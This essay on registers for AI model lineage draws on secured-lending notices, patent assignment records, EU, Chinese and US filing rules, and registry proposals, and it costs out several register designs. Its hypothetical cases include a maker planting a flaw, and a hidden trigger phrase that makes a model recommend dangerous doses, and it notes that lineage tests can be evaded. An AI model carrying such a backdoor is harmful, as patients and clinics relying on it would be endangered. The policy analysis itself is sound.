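Suppose a bakery borrows money against its ovens, flour and unpaid invoices. It would be hard to keep an up-to-date list of the flour in a register, so under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, American lenders file only a short notice, called a financing statement. All 50 states and the District of Columbia have adopted the revised Article 9.

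CALI's *Part V Perfecting an Article 9 Security Interest* explains that the notice needs only the borrower's name, the lender's name and a description of the property. It doesn't have to state the size of the loan or include the contract. A second lender who searches for the bakery's name finds the notice and asks for details. The bakery can require the first lender to confirm how much the bakery owes and which property secures the loan. This keeps sensitive terms out of the public file, but the search takes longer.

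A notice doesn't prove that a loan exists. A lender can file before agreeing a loan, and the notice may stay on file after the borrower has repaid. If the lender never files, the contract still binds the borrower, but a later lender who does file will usually rank first. If the borrower goes bankrupt, the unfiled claim normally loses its priority, and the lender has to share what remains with ordinary creditors.

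Small filing errors can therefore be expensive. In *In re Kinderknecht* (2004), the equipment maker Deere lost its priority because it had filed under the borrower's nickname, "Terry", instead of his legal name, "Terrance". In 2008, lawyers handling the repayment of one General Motors financing mistakenly filed a document ending the notice for another, a $1.5 billion loan from JPMorgan. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the document was effective because JPMorgan had approved its filing, even though nobody had intended to end that notice.

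Filing offices accept notices without deciding whether they are legally correct, which also makes abuse easy. Powell (2017), a Delaware lawyer, describes bogus filings meant to defraud or harass people, and says prison inmates make many of the harassing ones. Several states let officials reject or remove suspicious notices. Powell objects that an official may remove a genuine notice by mistake, and that restoring it may not put the lender back in the same position. For example, another lender might search the file and make a loan before anyone corrects the error.

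### Patents and stale ownership records

Many people can use the same patented invention or AI model at once. But a patent starts with an official grant, which gives it a number and a first recorded owner. No office issues models, so a register of model transfers would lack this starting point.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) examines an invention before granting a patent, but it does little to check later transfers and doesn't decide whether they are valid. *The USPTO Patent Assignment Dataset* (Marco, Myers and colleagues, 2015) describes about 6 million transactions recorded between 1970 and 2014. Recording is voluntary, and an unrecorded sale can still bind the buyer and seller.

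Someone who does not record may lose priority. Suppose Ines sells a patent to Jon on 1 March and sells it again to Kay on 1 May. Kay pays without knowing about Jon. The law gives Jon three months to record his purchase, so he keeps the patent if he records by 1 June. If he records on 15 June, Kay gets it. Even a careful search on 1 May could not have protected Kay against an unrecorded sale made in the previous three months.

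Marco and colleagues found that the median delay between signing a transaction and recording it was 21 days, but the average was 182 days because people recorded some transactions years late. Most of these transactions were transfers from inventors to their employers. *Patent assertion entities and patent ownership transparency* (Sterzi, 2020) excluded first filings and those employer transfers, and found a median delay of 37 days and an average of about 211 days for 2003 to 2015.

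Other transactions are never recorded. One patent in Marco and colleagues' study had twelve recorded transactions, including a 2004 sale by two companies, one of which had never appeared in the records as an owner. A lender had also recorded a claim on the patent but no release. That could mean the debt was still unpaid, the lender no longer existed, or nobody had filed the release.

The USPTO caused some of the gaps in the public data. In May 2026, *USPTO Data Error Kept Patent Assignment Files From Public* (Davis, 2026) reported that the office had mistakenly withheld hundreds of thousands of ownership records for years. Ten days later, *'Hidden' USPTO patent assignment data clouds IP business deals* (Robertson, 2026) put the number at more than 1.4 million. For comparison, the latest version of the USPTO's *Patent Assignment Dataset* contains 10.5 million transactions. Earlier researchers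 may therefore have wrongly concluded that some owners had not filed their transfers.

### What makes people register

Patent records are useful for comparing incentives because people file many kinds of transaction in the same place. Marco and colleagues found that sales and loans had some of the shortest filing delays, while mergers and name changes had much longer ones. A buyer or lender who delays risks losing to a rival claimant, but a company that has only changed its name usually has no such rival.

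A legal duty to record doesn't necessarily make people do so promptly. A 1944 executive order requires US government agencies to record their interests in patents. Marco and colleagues identified about 101,000 patents issued from 1981 to 2014 with a government interest noted on the front page or in the assignment records. Only 42% had an entry in the assignment records, and the true share may be lower because some patents with a government interest may appear in neither source. In 2008, the National Institutes of Health filed about 8,600 entries, some for agreements dating back to 1981.

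Owners also have little reason to maintain records for patents they plan to abandon. Among patents for which owners paid only the first renewal fee, 7.4% had a recorded change of ownership in the first three years after grant, compared with 4.0% in years four to seven. For patents with two fees paid, the share fell only from 8.1% to 7.4%. Marco and colleagues suspect that many buyers of soon-to-lapse patents didn't bother to record their purchases, though fewer people may have bought those patents in the first place.

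Some patent owners deliberately delay recording a purchase. Secrecy can stop rivals from learning the owner's plans and make it harder for a target to negotiate or challenge the patent early. Sterzi studied patent assertion entities, which make money by demanding licence fees or suing instead of making products. For every extra ten days between buying a patent and suing over it, these companies took almost four days longer to record the purchase, compared with about two days for other businesses.

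Part of this pattern is automatic, because a company that sues later has more time to record late. The difference between the two groups is better evidence of strategy. But lawsuits can't explain most delays, since buyers later sued over the patents in only about 0.9% of the transactions Sterzi analysed. Patent assertion entities also recorded their purchases faster than other businesses, taking 124 days on average compared with 215.

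Owners have a stronger incentive to register something if they can't use it otherwise, at least when officials can easily check. Police can see a missing number plate, and an airport can see an aircraft's registration marks. But a company can use a patented invention in its own factory for years without anyone asking whether it has recorded its purchase of the patent. Even for cars, the need for plates makes owners register the vehicle but gives them no reason to disclose that it was once flooded.

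With credit, by contrast, the lender wants the entry and can refuse to pay out until it is in place. Airlines also have a reason to cooperate. According to the International Registry, export credit agencies, which are government-backed lenders and insurers, offer discounts to some airlines based in countries that have joined the treaty. The resulting records are most complete for property that people borrow against. If the bakery buys an oven with cash, it has no reason to file anything, so the notice file won't show who owns the oven.

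## Registers of AI models that exist or have been proposed

No office issues AI models, but several governments now require developers to file information about some models or the products that contain them. These filings mostly concern safety and content. The main public source of information about which models were derived from which is still a privately run website.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

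The AI Act requires a central database of AI systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, providers enter data about their own systems, and public bodies that use those systems also add entries.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, as amended in 2026, lists thirteen items for a high-risk system. They include the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is available. None identifies the system's parent or base model. Two recruitment tools built on Alder could have separate, unconnected entries, so nobody could use the database to find every product affected by a flaw in Alder. Dogwood would probably not appear, because a dosing tool is normally high-risk as a medical device and not as an Annex III use.

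Article 71 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to check an entry before it appears in the EU database. Some providers must upload a certificate from an outside assessor, and authorities can investigate later. Most entries will be public, but Article 49 puts systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a secure section. Providers must keep their details up to date, so the database would show a change of provider but not a sale of the provider's shares.

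Under the tiers set out in Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a provider that fails to register can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and one that supplies misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems has no entries yet. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission would open it in the second half of 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules but not the article containing the duty to register. On one reading, companies have therefore had to register since 2 August 2026, a duty that would be hard to enforce because the database hasn't opened.

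The Commission also wanted to drop registration for Annex III systems that their own providers judge not to be high-risk. Industry welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned of an enforcement loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the proposal failed, but the final law simplified the register entries. Providers must still name the exemption they rely on but no longer have to summarise their reasons, which will make doubtful exemptions harder for outsiders to challenge.

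### Notifying the EU about the most advanced models

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to notify the Commission separately, with evidence that the model meets the threshold. Providers can argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject that argument. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has reported it. The Commission examines these models more closely than a county recorder examines a deed, but only to decide their legal status.

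Article 52 does not require disclosure of the model's parent, but a modifier has to count the original model's compute, so its evidence would probably reveal the parent to the Commission. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection, but Article 52 does not require the list to show how models are related, so the public might not learn which model is the parent.

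*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, by the European Commission, explains that since August 2026 the AI Office can demand access to a model for testing, fine the provider, or require the provider to withdraw or recall the model. The document does not give the number of notified models.

### China's filings

Under rules China issued in 2021, companies must make a filing for algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a basic filing of the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment, due within ten days of launch. A provider that refuses to correct a breach can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

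Public generative AI services go through a stricter process. The provider submits test results and other documents to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and in practice cannot launch until the regulator accepts them. The regulator publishes the names of accepted services but not the documents. It had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and has accepted more since.

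This system records more ancestry than the European ones. An application that only calls a model already on file can use a quicker local registration, which 105 applications had completed by the end of 2024. The application's provider must display the name and filing number of the underlying model. This identifies only the model that the application calls, which may have undeclared ancestors of its own.

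### Filing duties in the United States

The US has no federal register of models. McKernon and colleagues describe President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and report how they protected the weights. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the proposal.

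Among US state laws, California's SB 53 comes closest to creating a register of AI models. It requires frontier developers to publish a report on their own websites when they release a new model, and the largest must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of some risk assessments. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require the public reports to name the model from which a new one was derived, no official approves them, and nobody has to collect them in one place.

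New York City has kept a narrower register since a 2019 executive order. It lists the algorithmic tools that city agencies use, with each tool's purpose and start date. Later entries also give the type of model and details of the training data. The register helps residents find out what an agency uses, but it doesn't cover models that no agency uses.

### Hugging Face as a private register

Hugging Face has far more entries than any of these schemes. Horwitz and colleagues counted over 1.5 million models there in 2025, with more than 100,000 added each month. If that rate has held, the site now has about three million. Anyone can upload a model and view almost everything on a public page.

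Uploaders face no penalty for leaving out a parent model, and fewer than 30% of the models had one listed. Hugging Face scans files for malware but does not verify a model's ancestry. An account name may change hands or conceal its owner, so the site is also weak evidence of who controls a model.

### The case for a national registry

Governments know only what AI companies choose to tell them about their models. To change this, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that each country register models with capabilities near or slightly above those of GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over its weights.

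Using an unregistered model would be illegal, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration. Developers who made deceptive disclosures could lose their registration. Hadfield and colleagues expect that most honest companies would comply, which would let investigators concentrate on the rest.

The proposal doesn't explain what happens to derivatives. If a registered open model had a thousand fine-tunes, their makers might each need to register, or the original entry might cover them all. It is also unclear whether the fine-tunes would become illegal if the original developer lost its registration for lying.

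McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, later turned the idea into a detailed design. Developers would have to register a model before public release if it passed any of these thresholds:

- 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- 10¹⁴ tokens of training data
- 10¹² weights in use at a time
- 10²³ FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data about a high-risk subject, such as biological sequences or the effects of chemicals on humans, or if tests showed that it made dangerous work in such a field easier

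Alder and Birch would both fall outside the register. Alder used about one-seventeenth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Medical text made up only about 0.3% of the tokens behind Birch, so Birch would not count as a model trained mainly on a high-risk subject.

In the register McKernon and colleagues propose, related models could share an entry as a family. A new version would need a full submission if it exceeded the family's previous maximum size, compute or data by 20%, or did much better on a test of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise the developer would report little more than its name. This saves paperwork, but McKernon and colleagues accept that reliable tests of dangerous capabilities don't exist yet, so a cheap fine-tune that removed a model's safeguards might add only a name to the register.

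The family rule also assumes that developers are updating their own models. The recommended fields do not include one for a parent model made by another developer, and the design does not specify which family a merge of two companies' models would join. Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year, but a sale of the company could still go unrecorded because ownership structure is an optional field.

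*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. A register built on that principle would be short, and officials could track who owned each company. It would be little help in tracing a model after its weights had left the developer.

### Proposals for lineage records

Other researchers have focused on ancestry. Wang (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, argues that model cards trace ancestry poorly, are hard for software to read, and offer developers little reward for writing them consistently. Wang's prototype, the unified model record, gives each model a machine-readable file that links to the models upstream and downstream of it. Developers have less to write when a new model takes most of its design from an existing one. Birch's developer,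 for example, might only need to add the medical data, training settings and new test results. Reducing the work is a good way to get more records, though those records may still be inaccurate.

Horwitz and colleagues propose a lineage graph called the Model Atlas. It would rely less on what developers declare, because software would infer missing links between models and missing properties, partly from the models' weights. It is meant to help people trace a model's origins, study trends and find a suitable model instead of training another. Search currently works poorly. Tens of thousands of models on Hugging Face were trained on ImageNet, which includes pictures of peacocks, but a search for "peacock" found fewer than 100.

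Such a graph can easily represent merges, where one model has more than one parent. The first version shows about 63,000 models in 28 separate groups, with more than 65,000 links. If each model had at most one parent, there would be just under 63,000 links, so at least 2,000 links must connect models to additional parents.

The atlas would not establish who owns a model or has permission to sell it, and it would omit many private models. Some of its inferred links would also be wrong, which matters little for studying trends but a lot when a company is accused of breaching a licence.

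### Objections and replies

A common objection to registers is that they would burden small developers. McKernon and colleagues agree that excessive reporting could slow development and overburden start-ups, so they would set high thresholds and ask mainly for information that developers already have. This answer is convincing for a register of frontier models, but much less so for one that covers most derivatives. If each of the 100,000 models added to Hugging Face every month took half an hour to register, registration would take 50,000 hours a month, the equivalent of about 300 full-time jobs. Letting derivatives reuse their parents' records, as Wang suggests, would reduce this work.

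Hadfield and colleagues would keep the disclosures confidential to protect trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues would let the public check whether a model is registered, but see little else. They would accept a description of the architecture too general for a rival to copy, and would not initially ask for the sources of training data. But a confidential register gives buyers almost no notice. A clinic could confirm that a model was registered without learning what it was made from.

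Confidential entries in a register also attract thieves, and the proposed ones could include test results that show how to misuse a model. McKernon and colleagues recommend restricting access to approved officials and following recognised security standards. Those measures would help, but every extra field would still increase the damage from a breach. A register of model ancestry needs hashes and parent links more than dangerous test results, so it could be a less attractive target.

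The hardest objection is that registration could give the state control over which models people may publish. Hadfield and colleagues reply that their registry need not impose safety requirements. McKernon and colleagues exclude licensing and deny that the register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they list licensing, restricted access and mandatory off-switches among the policies it could later support. If it is illegal to use an unregistered model, an official who can refuse or cancel a registration can effectively ban that model. The replies would be stronger if the law limited refusals to missing or false information and allowed a quick appeal.

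### Recording, licensing or conclusive registration

No office in any of these schemes examines a model's ancestry and guarantees the result, so none is a conclusive registry. Most are closer to deed recording, but a developer who files does not gain priority over a rival claimant, which is the benefit that makes people record deeds.

| Scheme | Closest to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk database | Recording, with some licensing | Providers file their own information, but must first assess the system and sometimes need an outside certificate |
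| EU notification of systemic-risk models | Recording | Providers need no permission to release a model, although the Commission can decide its status and order a recall |
| China's algorithm filing | Recording | The provider can file after launch |
| China's generative AI filing | Licensing | In practice, the regulator must accept the filing before launch |
| California's SB 53 reports | Recording | Developers publish their own statements without official approval |
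| Hugging Face | Recording | The site publishes what uploaders declare without verifying ancestry |
| National registry proposals | Recording, with a risk of licensing | Officials mainly collect information, but nobody may use an unregistered model that meets the threshold |
| Unified model record | Recording | Authors write the records, and no office guarantees them |
| Model Atlas | A title company's private index | Researchers would organise the evidence and infer missing links, without any power to settle rights |

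## Which kind of register suits model lineage

A government creating a register of model derivatives would have to decide whether a wrong entry could be challenged, as in a recording system, or would be final, as in a conclusive title registry. No country has tried either approach for model lineage, so most of what follows is inference from land registers, liability law and current lineage tests.

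### What an entry can settle

Land ownership exists because the law recognises it, so a statute can make Hana the owner of Ellen's house once the registry enters her name. A model's ancestry is a fact about the past, and no statute can change it. If somebody made Dogwood by merging Birch and Cedar, a register entry that lists only Birch doesn't remove Cedar's contribution from the weights. A legislature could order courts to ignore Cedar, but any flaw that came from Cedar would still be in Dogwood.

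An entry can create a presumption, meaning that courts and buyers accept the declared parents until somebody produces better evidence. It makes sense to give more weight to entries that developers file at the time of training. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can reconstruct a model's training history afterwards, because repeating the training gives a different result. Lineage tests can recover part of that history, but an examiner two years later would mostly be checking the developer's own records.

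By contrast, a register entry could settle who is legally answerable for a release. Company registers already work in a similar way. McKernon and colleagues point out that a company has to name an agent who can accept lawsuits on its behalf. A law could let a company register as the responsible party for Dogwood and prevent it from later denying that role.

| Question | Could an entry settle it? |
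|---|---|
| What does the model descend from? | No, but it could create a presumption |
| Who made each change? | No, though a signed record is good evidence |
| Who holds which rights? | Partly, but earlier developers could lose the protection of their licences |
| Who owes regulatory duties? | Yes, if the law attaches the duties to the registered party |
| Who pays for harm? | It could settle whom the victim can sue, but the final shares depend on what caused the harm |

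### Would a clean entry hide too much?

A land register can list only the current owner because registration extinguishes most old claims, but a flaw in a model persists whether or not anyone knows where the model came from. If researchers discovered that a certain phrase makes Alder recommend dangerous doses, clinics using Dogwood, which derives from Alder, would need a warning. A register that showed only Dogwood's current seller wouldn't help anyone find those clinics.

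Some evidence suggests that people rarely trace flaws through lineage today. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in applications. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced lineage beyond a model's immediate parent. When they suspected a flaw in a parent, both groups relied more on testing their own model's behaviour than on systematically tracing its dependencies. If such testing works well enough, hiding a model's history would do little harm.

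However, missing records seem to be part of the reason. In the same survey, 40.0% of publishers and 45.3% of users named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing. Fewer than one in ten invitees took part, so these figures are rough. Testing is also unlikely to reveal a flaw that depends on a particular phrase unless the tester already knows the phrase. With lineage records, Alder's developer would know whom to warn, and the clinics would learn from the warning what to test for.

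The objection to hiding history therefore holds for flaws, but a register could still show buyers a one-page summary and keep the full lineage for investigators. If some parent models were trade secrets, the registrar could search the confidential entries and send out the warnings.

### The case for conclusive entries

A record that anyone can reopen is inconvenient for people who need a firm answer. A buyer has to investigate it, and an insurer has to allow for the doubt. An injured person may spend years in court finding out which of several companies was at fault.

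In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) argues for settling the last of these problems in advance. For high-risk AI systems, Bertolini would make a single operator, the party that controls the system and profits from it, strictly liable. The victim would have one party to sue, and the operator could insure against the risk, include the cost in its prices and recover money from others in the supply chain. Bertolini considers joint liability inadequate because it is often unclear which of many possible risks caused an AI accident.

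In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a similar rule, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. Bertolini's main criticism is that several parties could count as operators of the same system. The software seller, the clinic and a hosting company might all qualify as operators of Dogwood. A conclusive register entry could fix this by naming one of them as the operator before anything went wrong.

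A register would help victims less where the law already gives them someone to sue. The EU's new product liability rules aim to ensure that there is always one business in the supply chain that can be held liable, according to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*. A register would help more where companies dispute who made or modified the product.

A register can be certain about who is responsible for a model without being certain about which models it was derived from. An insurer would be worse off with a guaranteed but false lineage, because it might not realise that hundreds of its customers depended on the same parent model.

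### Open recording

The simplest design is an office that publishes signed and dated records without checking their contents. To compare it with the alternatives, suppose Cedar's anonymous maker falsely claims to have trained Cedar from scratch. Dogwood's seller, who made Dogwood by merging Birch and Cedar, lists only Birch. Harbour, a company unaware of either lie, then buys Dogwood and sells it to more clinics.

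Under open recording, the lie about Cedar would stay on file until somebody disproved it. It would do little harm to Dogwood's record, because Dogwood also descends from Alder through Birch. But a search for Alder's descendants would miss any other models built on Cedar.

The seller's omission would be more dangerous. If someone found that Cedar's maker had planted a flaw, a search for Cedar's descendants wouldn't find Dogwood, and the clinics would get no warning. Harbour would be stuck with the flaw and with any breach of Cedar's licence. It could use the false record as evidence against the seller, but that would help only if the seller still had money.

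Critics could reasonably say that Hugging Face already provides this service and that the results are poor. In an official register, by contrast, nobody could quietly edit an old entry, and a company could face a penalty for a false one. That should improve the records of established companies but would do little about anonymous accounts.

### Recording with spot checks

The office could also test some entries. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples a 7-billion-weight model in about two minutes on an ordinary computer, without a graphics chip. At that speed, a hundred computers could scan two million such models in four weeks.

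A scan would probably expose the lie about Cedar if the office had Alder in its reference collection. The office couldn't question Cedar's maker, but it could correct the entry and notify anyone who had listed Cedar as a parent.

The seller would have a better chance of hiding Cedar. The tool's routine scan flags a possible merge only if a model matches bases from different families, and Birch and Cedar both come from Alder. Dogwood would look like an ordinary descendant of Alder, consistent with the seller's declaration. To find the gap in the declaration, the office would have to compare Dogwood with Birch and notice how much of Dogwood was not explained by Birch. Ideally, it would use the file from before quantisation, which it could require from anyone selling a medical model.

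Harbour could order the same check before buying Dogwood. A pass would be useful evidence but not a guarantee, because these tests can't detect distillation and a skilled person can disguise a model's weights.

False accusations are the main drawback. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) acknowledges that lineage findings can affect intellectual property claims and compliance decisions. If the office wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the two million models, it would make 2,000 false accusations. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so their tool reports a result as unresolved when the estimated probability of descent is between 50% and 90%. It also never treats a blank parent field as a false claim. An office should take similar care and let the uploader reply before it publishes a finding.

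### Conclusive entry after examination

In this design, an examiner would inspect the training records, test the weights and then register a lineage that nobody could dispute. Anyone who suffered a loss because of a mistake could claim compensation.

The examiner would have nobody to interview about Cedar and no training records to inspect. If the examiner refused to register Cedar, honest developers who had built on it might be unable to register their own models. If the examiner accepted the maker's false account, it would be entered in the register as official fact.

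If the examiner missed that Dogwood's seller had omitted Cedar, the entry would name Birch as the only parent. Even if Cedar caused the bad dosing advice, Birch's developer might have to pay for it, because the law would prevent the developer from proving that Dogwood had another parent. Judges would probably look for exceptions to such an unfair rule, and with enough exceptions the entry would become a presumption anyway.

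Harbour would do best under this design. Even if Cedar's licence banned commercial use, Harbour could keep selling Dogwood and leave Cedar's maker to claim compensation. The law could give innocent buyers this protection from licence claims without also making the lineage indisputable.

Supporters could reply that an examiner would catch many lies that a filing clerk would miss, and that developers would keep better records if they expected an examination. Both are good reasons to examine important models, but neither requires the result to be final. Arruñada and Garoupa note that a land register that makes too many mistakes can go bankrupt paying compensation, and that owners can't recover the cost of registration if their land loses value. The second problem is worse for models, because most become outdated within a few years.

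### Rebuttable ancestry with a conclusive responsible party

The last design combines an open, spot-checked record of ancestry with a conclusive entry naming the responsible party. Anyone could challenge the listed parents, but a company that had agreed to answer for Dogwood couldn't tell an injured patient to sue somebody else. The patient would still have to prove the claim, and the company could recover money from others who had contributed to the harm.

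If a test linked Cedar to Alder, the office would correct Cedar's entry. The entry would also show that Cedar had no responsible party, so a company thinking of using Cedar would know it might have nobody to recover money from.

When the seller's omission was discovered, the office would add Cedar to Dogwood's lineage and could penalise the seller. The patient's claim wouldn't have to wait for this, because the seller would be answerable whatever Dogwood's parents were. Harbour would register as the responsible party for the copies it sold, and the original seller would remain answerable for earlier ones, so that a company couldn't escape its liabilities by transferring the entry to a shell company.

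The rule would need an exception for companies that never agreed to the entry, since a fraudster could try to register an unrelated wealthy company. The office would have to confirm consent with the company directly, which should be much easier than confirming what went into a model.

The registered company could end up paying for other people's mistakes, especially if an upstream developer was anonymous or bankrupt. EU product liability law already puts much of that risk on the manufacturer of the finished product. Dogwood's original seller counts as the manufacturer because it makes the clinic software and sells it under its own name, so the register would mainly make its liability more predictable. A reseller such as Harbour is normally liable only if it fails to name the manufacturer or its own supplier, so registering would be a new burden for it. Upstream developers might also become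 careless if somebody else always paid first, so the law should leave them liable for defects they introduce.

The mixture seems to suit models best because it gives victims and buyers a firm answer without requiring the office to be certain about the past.

### What the designs might cost

Examining two million models at an invented price of $100 each would cost $200 million, or $10 million if only the 5% with the most use or risk were examined. The table also includes three other invented prices: $1 to file a record, 10 cents for an automatic scan, and $50 to verify the identity and insurance of each of 50,000 responsible companies.

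| Design | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open recording | File two million records | $2 million |
| Recording with spot checks | File and scan all, examine 5% | $12.2 million |
| Conclusive entry | File and examine all | $202 million, plus compensation |
| Mixture | File and scan all, examine 5%, verify companies | $14.7 million |

The real number of models is higher than two million. Bin Adil and Aamir put Hugging Face's total at 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and examining them all at $100 each would cost $290 million. That price may also be too low, since even a first land registration in England costs more in fees. At $2,000 each, examining all two million models would cost $4 billion, and examining 5% of them $200 million.

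Whether a full examination is worthwhile depends on the losses it would prevent. Suppose that examining every model, at $100 each, would prevent $50 million in losses, 90% of them from the selected 5%. Examining the selected models would cost $10 million and prevent $45 million in losses, while examining the rest would cost $190 million and prevent only another $5 million. Even if the office selected badly and its 5% accounted for only 40% of the losses, the rest would still not be worth examining. With the same poor selection, they would be worth examining if total preventable losses were $500 million, because the unselected models would then account for $300 million.

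Download counts alone would be a poor way to choose the 5%. Few people may download Cedar directly, even if Dogwood is in hundreds of clinics. The office should also count the use of a model's descendants, and reconsider its selection when a model becomes popular.

### Compensation and insurance

A fully conclusive register would need a compensation fund, which the government could finance through registration fees. Charging base-model developers for each declared descendant would give them a reason to discourage declarations. A fee based on the seller's revenue would avoid this. The mixture would need a much smaller fund, mainly to cover mistakes about who had agreed to be responsible. Insurance would cover most of the harm caused by the models themselves.

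A responsible party that can't pay is of little use to a victim. In *Three Ceilings*, Bauer (2026) studies a similar problem with experts who use AI and promise to pay if their work fails. The promise is worth only as much as courts will enforce and the expert can afford. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, compares six types of work in four jurisdictions. Ability to pay was the tighter limit in 3 of the 24 combinations when insurance covered AI, and in 11 when it didn't. These results rest on assumed inputs, but they support requiring proof of insurance before a company can register.

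Suitable insurance may become harder to find. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Injuries caused by AI defects generally remain insurable for now, so Dogwood's seller might still find cover. Reliable lineage records would help insurers set prices, which they struggle to do because they can't see which models their customers use.

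Even with perfect records, a widely used parent model would be hard to insure. Suppose 1,000 products each have a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the average total is $1 million, and a $2 million fund would cover the losses in more than 99% of years. If the losses would all come from one flaw in Alder, the average is still $1 million, but there is a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million.

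Real losses would fall between these extremes, since products use the same parent in different ways. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports a reinsurance broker's warning that flaws in popular models could cause losses across industries and countries at once. Insurers could respond by limiting how much they cover for products descended from any one parent. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies currently pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

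Governments could cover losses above a certain level. The US does this for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and Britain created a similar scheme after IRA bombings in London. CSIS cautions that the nuclear scheme covers only about a hundred reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator. Nobody knows how many products descend from a popular open model, so the risk to a government would be much less predictable. It would be sensible to limit public cover to products with a complete register entry.

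### Getting people to register

Making a register easy to fill in may matter more than protecting publishers' secrets. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, about 64% of publishers said that time pressure often or always prevented complete documentation, while only about 13% said the same about competition. Some publishers may have been reluctant to admit to secrecy, but software that recorded the parent model and settings during training would address the more common complaint.

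Governments could also offer a safe harbour, which protects people from certain penalties if they meet set conditions. For example, a developer who filed promptly and corrected mistakes could avoid fines for an incomplete record. Critics would worry that companies would file paperwork but ignore safety. The protection should therefore not cover deliberate lies or limit victims' claims.

Hospitals and public agencies could refuse to buy unregistered models. McKernon and colleagues go further and propose fining businesses that use a frontier model without checking its registration, much as pharmacies must check that a prescription comes from a licensed doctor. They expect this to work best for sales between businesses. For a lineage register, the rule could apply only to commercial products in areas such as medicine, so hobbyists could still share models freely.

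Hosting sites could require uploaders to name a model's parent before publishing it. They should also accept "none" and "unknown", since people who have to give an answer may invent one. Chae and colleagues suggest making well-documented models more visible and removing models that people repeatedly misuse. Removing a model seems too harsh when its record has an honest gap, but a site could rank it lower in search results.

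Courts could give sellers another reason to keep records. If Dogwood's seller couldn't say which models it had merged, a court could presume that the flaw was already in Dogwood when the seller supplied it. The seller could rebut this with test results. To protect small firms from gaps they didn't create, the presumption should apply only when a seller fails to record a model's immediate parents. If everyone recorded that one step, investigators could combine the records to trace a model's full lineage.

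### Leaks, foreign hosts and private copies

No incentive will make a thief register a leaked model. Its original developer could file the hash and a sample of the weights, which would help the office recognise later derivatives. Companies that sold those derivatives could register as responsible for them, but whoever leaked the model would probably remain unknown.

A national register would also have little power over a foreign website. McKernon and colleagues recommend national registers because governments can enforce them, and they also recommend shared international standards. A country could require a domestic company to register any foreign model it used in a product, but it couldn't realistically stop individuals from downloading the same model.

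Private copies are the hardest to track. If a clinic fine-tuned Dogwood on its own computers and never shared the result, a scan of public websites wouldn't find it. The register could still help the clinic's supplier send a warning about Dogwood, but only the clinic would know which of its models to check.
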